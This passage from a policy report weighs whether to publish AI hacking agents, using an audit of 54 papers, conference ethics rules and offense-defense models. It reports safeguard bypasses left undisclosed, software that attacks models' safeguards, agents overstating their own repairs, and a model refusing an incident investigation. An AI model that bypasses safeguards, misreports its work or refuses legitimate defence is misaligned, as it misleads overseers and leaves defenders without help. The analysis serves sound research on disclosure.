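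The duty to publish also depends on how a model is deployed. If a company uses a model only internally, it sends summaries of its risk assessments to a state office, and the public doesn't see them. The unreleased model behind Anthropic's five attacks in October seems to fall into this category.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The code treats cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. Its definition is broader than California's because it covers models that lower the barriers for human attackers. It also names automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation.

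Signatories send a detailed report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. This lets the regulator see evidence that would be dangerous to publish, which is a reasonable answer to the problem Anthropic faced in April. But maintainers and hospitals deciding how quickly to install patches have to rely on the summary.

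## What do academic researchers release?

California's law covers only the largest AI companies, and most academics who build hacking agents do not train frontier models. The EU's AI Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. However, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, point out that releasing an agent as open source might still bring it under the Act if the agent counts as high-risk. In practice, academics answer mainly to the conferences that publish their papers. Conferences want other researchers to be able to check the results, which usually requires the code, but also want authors to think about who else might use it.

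### An audit of 54 papers

The best evidence on what academics do comes from *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025), which Happe and Cito have since extended to papers from 2026. They examined 54 papers on agents for penetration testing. In June 2026 they searched Scopus, a database of published research, and kept 35 of the 215 results. The other 19 are preprints they found among 186 papers that cite two early, influential papers. To qualify, a paper had to present an agent in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks, and report results from running it.

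Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven dimensions. They derived these from the conferences' rules for 2026 and from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of research ethics from the US Department of Homeland Security. Happe scored all the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. As a check, two AI models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored them with the same codebook, and both authors reviewed every disagreement.

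| Dimension | What the 54 papers reported |
|---|---|
| Ethics statement | 20 in a section of its own, 17 elsewhere in the text |
| Who is affected and who benefits | 30 named two or more groups, 24 named one |
| Harms against benefits | 4 weighed them and stated a decision, 20 only mentioned both |
| Dual use (attackers could use the agent too) | 19 with a concrete example, 12 in general terms |
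| Effect of future models | 2 foresaw more abuse, 7 only better results |
| Protection of the experiment | 18 with two or more measures, 31 with one |
| Ethics review | 1 reported a screening, 9 reported nothing although a review seemed warranted |
| Disclosure of new vulnerabilities | 1 found some and reported them |
| Disclosure of safeguard bypasses | None of the 9 that used a bypass; 3 others chose a model with weaker safeguards |
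| Release | 21 released code, 6 printed prompts only, 4 withheld or restricted the agent for security reasons, 23 did not say |
| Advice for defenders | 4 specific to AI attackers, 13 general |

Happe and Cito found that 31 papers (57%) recognised dual use, but only 8 (15%) reported a concrete mitigation. They count a mitigation as concrete if the researchers reported a vulnerability or bypass to someone who could fix it, restricted the agent for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Protections for the experiment, such as sandboxes, were far more common, at 91%. A sandbox stops the agent from damaging other people's systems during the research, but it offers no protection once someone else downloads the agent and runs it against other targets.

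The size of the gap depends on how one interprets the 23 papers that don't mention release. Half of the papers released code or prompts, and only 7% said they had withheld something for security reasons. Some authors who didn't mention release may have been cautious, but others may have been protecting a product or never tidied up their code. On their most generous assumptions, Happe and Cito find countermeasures in 70% of the papers. That figure treats all 23 as deliberately cautious and counts general security advice as a countermeasure.

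Of the papers that released code or prompts, 70% acknowledged dual use, compared with 44% of the rest. This is weak evidence that open researchers are more careful. 23 of the 27 other papers said nothing about release, and researchers who skip that question probably skip related ones. With only 27 papers in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

More troublingly, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards in nine papers (17%), including Happe and Cito's own first paper on the subject, and none of the nine mentioned telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see a bypass as a by-product that isn't worth reporting. Yet bypasses are the part of a method where coordinated disclosure could work, because a developer can at least try to fix a safeguard.

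Happe and Cito measured only what papers report, so they count a researcher who told OpenAI about a bypass but didn't say so in the paper as not having told OpenAI. Five of the 54 papers are their own. They excluded benchmarks and automatic exploit generators, and only one paper in the set found new vulnerabilities, so the results apply more to agents like ARTEX than to methods for finding unknown flaws. They also didn't follow the agents after release, so they can't say whether anyone misused the agents as attackers misused ARTEX.

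### What the conferences require

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) warns that researchers can help attackers by disclosing tools, methods or vulnerabilities. It suggests that authors often neglect ethics because they don't realize what their work might lead to. The audit supports this only in part, because most authors knew that attackers could use their agents, though few reported doing anything about it.

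Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. "Conditional" covers rules that apply only to some papers, as well as recommendations.

| What a paper must include | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | EuroS&P | ACM CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titled ethics section | Yes | Yes | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |
| Analysis of who is affected | Yes | No | No | Conditional | No | No |
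| Benefits and harms | Yes | Conditional | Yes | Conditional | Yes | No |
| Mitigations | Yes | Conditional | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |
| Dual use | Conditional | No | No | Conditional | No | No |
| Ethics board review | Conditional | Conditional | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |
| Coordinated disclosure | Conditional | Conditional | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |

All six conferences can reject a paper that does not comply with their ethics policies, but EuroS&P and AsiaCCS explain theirs in only a sentence or two. USENIX, an association that runs one of the leading conferences, had the strictest rules. It required authors to add an appendix on ethics, analyse how the work affects each group with a stake in it and attest that their plans for after publication were ethical. CCS refers authors to the USENIX policy and warns that approval from an ethics board is not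 always enough.

Only 20 of the 54 papers had a separate ethics section, so most would have failed these rules. But most were written before the rules existed, so the count shows the field's starting point rather than how researchers respond to the rules.

Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will lead to more mitigation. Authors can satisfy most of them by describing who might be harmed. An agent tested in an isolated laboratory usually needs no ethics review, and one that repeats known attacks finds no vulnerability to disclose. USENIX also let authors list the remaining risks if they had no mitigation. Happe and Cito therefore want conferences to ask authors directly about the conditions of release and help for defenders.

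Their scepticism seems justified, although nobody has tested the prediction. A researcher who has to write down why a release is worth the risk might occasionally decide it isn't. Only four of the 54 papers reported weighing the harms and reaching a decision, so there is little evidence about what happens when authors do this.

USENIX has already relaxed the strictest rule. For its 2027 conference, whose first papers were due in August 2026, it made the ethics appendix optional, though strongly encouraged. It expects established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis and wants to save the effort for work with new or substantial risks. Researchers who build a hacking agent now decide first whether their work needs a written analysis, though reviewers can still ask for more analysis or reject a paper on ethical grounds.

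USENIX Security still requires an appendix on open science, in which authors must say how to get the code and data behind their results or explain why they cannot provide them. USENIX accepts a paper only if everything that can be public is public. Under the *Ethics and open science policy*, it can immediately reject a paper for failing to share, even after conditional acceptance. The calls for papers are more flexible and let authors withhold material because of the risk of attacks. Even so, an author who is unsure about releasing an agent now faces a firm rule in favour of release, while discussing the danger is only recommended.

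### Reasons for withholding and releasing

In an early case of withholding, Fang, Bindu and colleagues left their GPT-4 agent's prompt out of *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). The agent exploited known flaws using their public descriptions. The researchers showed their findings to OpenAI before publication, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the prompt. They agreed to share it only on request. Members of this group wrote two of the four papers in the audit that withheld or restricted an agent for security reasons.

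A request from the company whose model carried out the attacks was a reasonable ground for caution. Fang and colleagues also argued that other well-known papers had withheld details. That shows the practice was respectable, but not that this prompt was dangerous. Withholding the prompt gave modest protection. The agent had only 91 lines of code, and Fang and colleagues named its framework and tools and explained that the prompt encouraged it to be creative, keep going and try different approaches. A competent programmer could have built a similar agent, though perhaps not as good.

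Happe and Cito, with a colleague, made the opposite choice in *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), a paper about agents that try to turn an ordinary Linux user's access into full control. They released the benchmarks, agents and run logs, arguing that criminals were already using language models and that defenders could study the logs to prepare. They added that models without safeguards, which people could run on their own computers, were not yet good enough for such attacks.

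Happe and colleagues now accept that recent progress weakens the last argument, the common defence that an agent is not capable enough to be misused. They cite research in which small models achieve competitive results, and a report that newer models improved the success rate of Cochise, a later agent by Happe and Cito, by a factor of 16 to 25. Anyone can connect a new model to an old agent, so an agent that was harmless when it was released may not stay harmless. Only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that better models would also make their agents easier to abuse.

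Benchmark authors can also release the test and withhold the answers. In *MOBILECYBENCH*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents find flaws in 13 Android apps. They wrote 495 probes, programs that check whether an attack has broken a rule the app should enforce. Home Assistant, for example, can unlock a front door when its owner's phone arrives home, so no other app should be able to fake the phone's location. A probe checks whether the location stored on the server has changed after the attack. One agent found a flaw that let another app fake the location, and the flaw is now public.

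The work uncovered 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues reported all of them, and maintainers had patched seven and acknowledged five more by the time of the paper. The researchers released the test software, the apps' environments and all the probes. They withheld the agents' exploits and run logs, along with most of the paired vulnerable and patched versions that show which flaw an exploit used. They plan to add these pairs as fixes ship.

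This is a sensible division because most of the secrecy is temporary. It also gives defenders a useful tool, since a maintainer can run the probes on an exploit that comes with a bug report. But the released material may still give attackers hints. The paper lists how many flaws the agents found in each app, and the probes show which rules an attacker might break. An agent with both has much less to search, and most of the 23 flaws had no patch when the paper appeared.

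Zhang and colleagues say little about why the benefits of release outweigh the risks. They state that they weighed the question as Cybench and BountyBench did and followed those benchmarks' choice to release. Zhang was also the first author of both. Models have improved greatly since those benchmarks were released, so the earlier decisions are a poor substitute for a new assessment.

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed case for openness. Their software coordinates small AI models to attack other models' safeguards and to look for flaws in code. They considered vetting people who ask for the software but decided to release it openly. They withheld only the harmful text that the attacked models produced, which researchers can request.

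Riegler and colleagues first argue that releasing the software adds little to what attackers can do, because a reader could rebuild it from the paper. If so, defenders could rebuild it too, and the release matters mainly to people who lack the skill or time. The researchers admit that lack of expertise is a real barrier for an average attacker. Finished software lowers that barrier. They expect well-resourced attackers to gain little, but Vapor Panda's use of ARTEX suggests that even such groups will use a free tool if it saves work.

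Their second argument is stronger. If AI companies decided who could use the software, nobody could independently test those companies' claims without their permission. Restrictions would also hurt regulators and poorly funded defenders most. This is a good objection to letting AI companies control access, but a university or a public body could vet requests instead.

Finally, Riegler and colleagues argue that restricting access only delays attackers, and that defenders also need the software soon. Both points are fair, but they do not show which side would gain more from the months of delay. Riegler and colleagues have not measured this, and they say they made the decision "not without reservation".

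### What reviewers cannot check

Researchers who withhold material from attackers often also withhold it from other researchers who need it to test their claims. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) disagreed with the conclusions that Fang and colleagues drew from their GPT-4 agent. Rohlf noted that they had released no prompts, code or model outputs, and that the agent could search the web. Without the logs, an outsider cannot tell whether the agent worked out an attack from the description of a flaw or found a published one. An outsider also cannot recheck the successes, which Fang and colleagues judged by hand.

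Fang and colleagues themselves could not establish why another team's agent had apparently performed much worse than theirs, because its details were not public. They guessed that the prompt was largely responsible. If they were right, the prompt they withheld was probably the most valuable part of their own agent, which is a good reason to keep it from attackers but also why a reviewer would want to see it.

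Missing logs limit what others can verify in *MobileCybench* too. Anyone can run the benchmark on a new agent and compare the scores. But Zhang and colleagues also report that the agents found 19 distinct vulnerabilities and that Claude Opus 5 refused in 42% of its runs. Outsiders can't check the refusals without the logs, and they have the paired versions for only five of the newly reported flaws.

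Reviewers can see material that the public does not. The 2027 USENIX rules ask authors to submit their code and data for confidential review even if they plan to withhold some of it afterwards. Riegler and colleagues also gave reviewers the full logs, including the harmful text. This is much better than asking reviewers to trust a summary, but researchers who later want to build on the work still cannot see the withheld material. There is also some risk of a leak. USENIX requires authors to share files through anonymous, untracked links, so they would not know if the wrong person had opened one.

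Some results are not easy to check even with complete files. Riegler and colleagues provide programs that recalculate most of their figures from the logs, but the share of attacks that produced harmful text depends on how they judged the responses. To check that figure, a reader has to request the responses and judge them again.

Researchers may also lack the necessary access to the models. *ExploitGym* used trusted-access programmes for its main experiments, with the models' safeguards turned off, so a university group outside those programmes could have every benchmark file and still be unable to repeat the results for Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

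## How can the gains to defenders and attackers be weighed?

Researchers who release hacking agents and those who withhold them usually agree that attackers and defenders could both use them, but disagree about who would gain more. No experiment has settled this for discovery methods, so both sides argue from general frameworks, past cases and simple models.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a framework for judging whether a publication will prevent more misuse than it causes. It followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first released only in part, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Teams that published similar models argued, borrowing from software security, that attackers would build their own anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

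Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments worked much better for software flaws than for AI research in general. Programmers can often patch a flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. No patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice on the phone, a habit criminals had already exploited with AI-generated speech. Discovery methods fall in between, because programmers can patch the flaws a method finds but not the method itself.

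### What would each side know anyway?

Publishing a method gives attackers little if they would soon have worked it out themselves or learned it from each other. That is probably true of a scaffold as simple as the one Anthropic described in April, but less likely to be true of an elaborate one that a company has refined over many projects.

Researchers often add that another team will soon publish the same idea. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every team publishes because it expects the others to, everything gets published, even when all of them would have preferred restraint. The principle is sound, but a team that holds back alone gives up the credit and protects hardly anyone.

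Defenders may also already know what a publication contains. A write-up can help by warning them of a danger, but only if they were unaware of it. The first accounts of Mythos Preview did a lot to alert defenders in April. By December 2026 few security teams can have missed the news, so a new write-up has to contain new information that defenders can use if it is to help them.

### Who can put the knowledge to use?

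Shevlane and Dafoe expect a publication to make the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who could apply it but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Each part of a publication has its own zone. A description of a clever scaffold mostly helps programmers who can build it, while the finished code also helps people who can't. Attackers who can design their own scaffold, as the operators of Hephaestus did, only save some time.

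AI models change both who can use a published description and who needs one. A model can turn a description into working code, so using one takes less skill than it did in 2020. But a model can also suggest its own scaffold, so fewer people need the description. Which effect is bigger may depend on which model the reader uses. In the DeepSec experiment, the published prompt added little to what the strongest model found but a lot to what a weaker one found.

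The balance also depends on how much of an attack the publication supplies. Given only a list of suspected flaws, an attacker still has to write an exploit, and a defender a fix. Some steps of a method help both equally. Removing false alarms, for example, saves time for anyone looking for flaws. Steps for testing patches mainly help defenders, so a developer who wants to publish only part of a method could start with those.

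### Does a fix exist, and does it reach users?

On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe also consider how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how hard it is to spread. Most memory errors can be fixed well, but fixes reach browser users much faster than they reach machines with faulty firmware such as EDK II. A method for finding browser flaws therefore seems safer to publish than an equally effective one for firmware. The biggest constraint on defenders may be the number of people available to write and check fixes, given how many reported open-source flaws still have no patch.

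The framework assigns no weights to its factors, so two people can agree on every factor and still disagree about the result. It also covers only security. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science, which could make a publication worth releasing even if it slightly favours attackers.

### Have earlier tools favoured defenders?

Security researchers have argued since the 1990s about full disclosure, the practice of publishing a flaw to force the vendor to act. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread to more targets, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. The effect was larger when researchers were reporting many flaws, perhaps because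 attackers choose times when defenders are busy.

That last finding is worrying now that AI has made every month busy. The case for full disclosure also applies poorly to discovery methods. Publishing a flaw puts pressure on one vendor, who can respond with a patch, while publishing a method puts pressure on every maintainer at once, including those already working as fast as they can.

SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, is a closer comparison for published code. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released it for free on 5 April 1995. It probed computers over a network and reported known weaknesses through a point-and-click interface. The release alarmed the press, and according to *Quotes about SATAN*, the Oakland Tribune compared it to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses".

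Response teams took a calmer view. The CERT Coordination Center (1995), which helps organisations handle attacks, examined an early copy of SATAN. It advised that the flaws were "not new", but that an easy tool for finding them raised the threat to anyone who had not fixed them. In *A Look at SATAN*, written for the US Department of Energy's response team, Fisher (1995) said that any system's safety depended on who used SATAN first. SATAN gave instructions for fixing the flaws it found, though a few had no satisfactory solution yet.

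The predicted disaster does not seem to have followed, but neither did widespread fixing of vulnerabilities. Farmer used SATAN to scan many popular websites more than a year later, and *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* reports that the web was still "as solid as a sieve", even though defenders had been able to download the same tool all that time.

SATAN is a good analogy for ARTEX, because both probe live systems and mostly look for known weaknesses. The analogy fits discovery methods less well. Administrators could prepare for SATAN by installing existing patches, and they could see its probes in their logs. They can do neither when a scaffold reads source code on a private machine, because the flaws it looks for have no patch and its search doesn't appear in the target's logs.

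Metasploit is a free collection of working exploits that professional testers and criminals both use. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that attackers who share tools this way also help defenders, who can study the tools and adapt. Defenders outnumber attackers and can pass on what they learn automatically, for instance by updating antivirus signatures. This works because a defender can see which flaw each exploit uses, but a defender who downloads a discovery scaffold doesn't learn which flaws other people will find with it.

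Happe and colleagues argue that these older tools all had a limit that AI agents lack. Metasploit gave many more people access to exploits, but the exploits came from a fixed set and a person chose the target. Fuzzers could find many kinds of flaws, but they needed substantial infrastructure and produced only findings. An AI agent is unpredictable, can do damage well beyond its task and needs little skill to run. The argument is convincing for ARTEX, but less so for a scaffold such as nano-analyzer, which is closer to a fuzzer because it only lists suspected flaws. That difference matters less as models get better at turning such lists into exploits.

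Anthropic prefers to compare language models with fuzzers. Carlini and colleagues recall that people feared large-scale fuzzing would help attackers find flaws faster, and concede that it did. But fuzzers are now essential to defence, and they believe language models will "eventually" follow the same path. They accept that attackers could have the advantage at first if AI companies release models carelessly. Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain in the short term. Both predictions are plausible, but neither is based on measurements of how much each side gains.

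Fuzzing is the best of these analogies because a fuzzer also searches for unknown flaws in private. But defenders benefited from more than publication. OSS-Fuzz also spent a great deal on running fuzzers for open-source projects, as Anthropic now does with its own scanner. An attacker with a fuzzer used to need an expert to turn a crash into an exploit, but the strongest models can now do that work.

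An older study of the zero-day market gives the analogy some support. HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws, worked on it with researchers from MIT and Harvard. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* reports that encouraging better discovery tools is a more efficient way to shrink attackers' stockpiles. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* gives the probable reason. In the researchers' model, the flaws that attackers and defenders found overlapped by 9% in young software but only 0.8% in mature software. With so little overlap, buying flaws one at a time seldom removes one that an attacker holds, so defenders have to find them in bulk.

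Defenders and attackers probably find more of the same flaws when they use the same AI models. This makes each fix more valuable, because it is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker knows about. It also makes a slow fix more dangerous, because an attacker is more likely to find the flaw in the meantime.

### A simple model of the race to a flaw

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these effects combine. Suppose a program contains a flaw that nobody knows about. Attackers find it at an average rate of a times per year, and defenders d times per year. After defenders find it, the fix takes t years. Each side searches independently and is as likely to succeed on one day as on any other.

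Attackers can find the flaw in time in two ways. They may find it before defenders do, with a chance of a/(a + d). Or defenders may find it first, with a chance of d/(a + d), and attackers may then find it during the t years before the fix arrives, with a chance of 1 − e^(−at). Adding the two routes together gives:

P = 1 − [d/(a + d)] × e^(−at)

| Case | a | d | Time to fix | Attackers find it first | Attackers find it during the repair | Total |
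|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | 1 | 4 | 3 months | 20% | 18% | 38% |
| Publication doubles both rates | 2 | 8 | 3 months | 20% | 31% | 51% |
| Publication doubles only the defenders' rate | 1 | 8 | 3 months | 11% | 20% | 31% |
| Both rates double and the time to fix halves | 2 | 8 | 1.5 months | 20% | 18% | 38% |
| Only the defenders' rate doubles, but so does the time to fix | 1 | 8 | 6 months | 11% | 35% | 46% |

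When both rates double, defenders are still four times as likely to find the flaw first. Attackers gain because they search twice as fast during the same three months it takes to fix the flaw. Halving the repair time cancels this gain exactly, since attackers get half as long to search at twice the speed.

Faster searching by defenders cannot remove this added risk. Even if defenders found the flaw immediately, attackers searching at twice the original rate would still have a 39% chance of finding it during the three-month repair. Equal help to both sides therefore favours attackers when fixes are slow. If a fix took a week, doubling both rates would raise the total chance of attackers finding the flaw before it was fixed only from 22% to 23%.

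In the last and most troubling row of the table, attackers gain nothing from the publication, but the risk still rises from 38% to 46% because the extra findings overwhelm the people who write the fixes.

The model leaves out a lot. Finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it, so the percentages overstate the danger from attackers who can't write exploits. On the other hand, a published patch gives attackers a strong hint before users have installed it, yet the model keeps the attackers' rate constant. It also assumes that somebody eventually finds the flaw, but many flaws go unnoticed until people stop using the software, and a published method may lead an attacker to some of these. The model also treats each flaw separately and ignores how much harm an attack would do.

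Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model all the flaws in a system together. Suppose a system has ten flaws, each side finds some of them independently, and defenders immediately fix all they find. If each side finds two, attackers end up with an average of 1.6 flaws that defenders missed. If each finds four, the average rises to 2.4, but if each finds eight, it falls back to 1.6. Better tools therefore help attackers at first, while the two sides mostly find different flaws, and help defenders once each side finds most of the flaws.

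In this example, the turning point comes when each side finds half the flaws. The best combination in the DeepSec tests found about 60% of the confirmed flaws in one product, but nobody knows how many other flaws all the combinations missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that defenders benefit when both sides tend to find the same flaws. But their example also assumes instant repair, which is its least plausible assumption given maintainers' backlogs.

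Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, built a much more detailed simulation of how an AI company should release a new model. Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers must find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. When both sides switched from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview at the same time, the simulated attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. When defenders got Mythos Preview and attackers kept the previous model, it fell to 0.26.

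The result agrees with the simple calculation but shares some of its assumptions, including a longer path for defenders. Landolt and colleagues also had no direct measurements of how fast each side works, so they had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the speeds from benchmark results. When they varied these estimates within the experts' range of disagreement, early access for defenders remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of trials. These trials do not rule out an error shared by all five simulated experts.

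### Are AI agents better at attack or repair?

In October 2026, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents exploit and repair software flaws in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* Two of the four researchers had also worked on *The Oracle's Gambit*. The team used five software environments with no public solution, including some with flaws that still had no patch. Agents had three hours to submit either an exploit or a repair. Purpose-built programs, rather than an AI judge, scored each submission from 0 to 1, and a repair also had to keep the software working.

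Repairs scored higher than attacks in two environments and lower in three. In two of those three, no repair earned any credit. The results varied just as much by agent. Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 averaged 0.59 and 0.32. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better at repair, averaging 0.23 against 0.13 for attack.

Heldt and colleagues also gave three agents 209 memory flaws that were already public. An attack counted as a success if it reproduced the observable signs of the flaw, which is easier than taking over a computer. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Opus 4.7 in 167 and 120. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 161 attacks and 175 repairs, but that difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 completed 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs, so a stronger model may widen the attackers' lead. In a separate set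 of cryptographic challenges, however, repairs succeeded more often than attacks in both environments.

The repairs often left the software open to attack. In 92 of 524 test intervals in which the original exploit had stopped working, another exploit succeeded. Heldt and colleagues also let agents attack and repair the same software in turns. Attackers, who could read each patch, won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender went first and changed the code. This figure overstates the attackers' success, because they also won whenever a repair broke the software or would not build. The agents also overrated their own repairs. Of the 12 repairs they reported as complete in the nonpublic environments, nine received less than full credit.

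Agents' average repair score rose in three of the five environments when they were told where the flaw was. In a smaller experiment with GPT-6 Sol, the same kind of hint improved one repair in nine, and attack scores fell slightly on average. The fall is weak evidence because only seven pairs of attacks could be compared, but hints do not necessarily help attackers more than defenders.

The study does not establish which side AI helps more overall. Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well, and a score of 0.5 for an exploit does not mean the same as 0.5 for a repair. They also tested agents working alone and did not compare people who had read a write-up with people who had not. For the simple model above, the results still suggest that AI may not speed up fixing vulnerabilities as much as finding them. If agents' patches often leave another way in, a person has to check them.

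### Between full release and silence

Developers can publish some parts of a method and hold back others, or let some people have it first. A delay is the simplest option, but it helps only if defenders use the method in the meantime, so keeping a scaffold from everybody for six months gives them no head start. Farmer and Venema handled this fairly well in 1995. According to the release plan in *Summary*, a mailing-list post, selected experts got SATAN 40 days before the public, and major sites got it three weeks before. The public could read the documentation at the same time as the major sites got SATAN, so other administrators also had time to prepare.

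How long a delay should be is hard to say, because a method has no patch to wait for. Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best delay for releasing Mythos Preview is 24 weeks if there are two flaws, but 12 weeks if there is only one. This result depends too much on the assumptions to serve as a deadline. Waiting also disadvantages defenders outside the early group, who may get the method only after it is out of date.

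Developers who offer early access must also decide who gets it. Large companies and well-known projects are the obvious choices, because fixing their software protects many people, but small projects may need the help more. Happe and colleagues warn that gatekeepers could limit access unfairly, particularly since most closed models come from American and Chinese companies. Governments may also interfere, as when the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let more organisations use Mythos Preview.

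Vetted access can continue after any delay ends. Heldt and colleagues published anonymised results and the scripts that reproduce their tables, but withheld the exploits, patches and run logs, and invited other researchers to apply for access. This keeps details of unpatched flaws private and the answers out of future models' training data. But someone has to check the applicants, and a single approved user can leak the files. A developer can't recall code once people have copied it, as the spread of ARTEX showed.

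A developer can reduce the risk of leaks by running the scaffold as a service, as Anthropic does with OSS Scanner. Happe and colleagues support open-weight models in general, but for models with strong hacking abilities they favour a similar arrangement, with identity checks on customers. The operator can log what people do and cut off anyone who abuses the service. But users must trust the operator with their code and knowledge of its flaws. They also depend on the operator's rules in an emergency. After an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, staff wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Opus. It refused because of its safeguards, so they used an open-weight model.

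Legal restrictions could do more harm. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms exports, added intrusion software to their list of controlled goods. Researchers objected that the rule would make it harder for them to share vulnerabilities across borders. The United States declined to implement it as written, and the members later narrowed it. Happe and colleagues conclude that any new rule should explicitly exempt research.

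Another option is to show a method to the companies whose models it uses before publishing it, as Fang and colleagues did with OpenAI. The companies could then watch for the published prompts or strengthen a weak safeguard. This takes researchers little effort, but attackers can reword a prompt, and the warning doesn't help if they run an open-weight model on their own computers. A company might also respond by blocking legitimate security work, or ask for silence mainly to avoid embarrassment. Researchers should therefore set a publication date when they notify a company, as they do when they report a flaw.

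Developers can also release a tool along with a way to detect its use. When SATAN came out, the Department of Energy's team offered Courtney, a program that watched for SATAN's characteristic probes and reported where they came from. The CERT Coordination Center warned that such detectors could become less effective as people modified SATAN. The same problem would arise with published attack agents, and Shevlane and Dafoe add that attackers can use a freely available detector to practise avoiding it. A scaffold that only reads source code is almost undetectable, except by the company that runs the model.

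Some developers have built limits into their tools. Christopher Klaus, who wrote a rival scanner called ISS, restricted one version to particular networks and said he had not heard of any intruders using it. This is weak evidence, because he was selling the product and victims may not have known which scanner an intruder had used. Anyone who can program, or ask a model to, can remove such a limit from open-source code.

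Happe and colleagues therefore want tool authors to publish a threat model that describes how someone could misuse or modify the scaffold. It would list the actions the scaffold should refuse and those it cannot reliably prevent because the model is unpredictable. They also want authors to name the exact models they tested and to try at least two, so that readers can tell what the scaffold contributes. Knowing this would help readers assess uplift as well as safety.

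A threat model would take little work compared with vetting users, and writing one might persuade an author to leave out a dangerous component. But a detailed list of weak safeguards also shows attackers which ones to remove, and it goes out of date as models improve. Authors could reduce both problems by describing the safeguards in general terms and repeating the tests when a much stronger model appears, although few academic teams have the money to keep retesting for an old paper.
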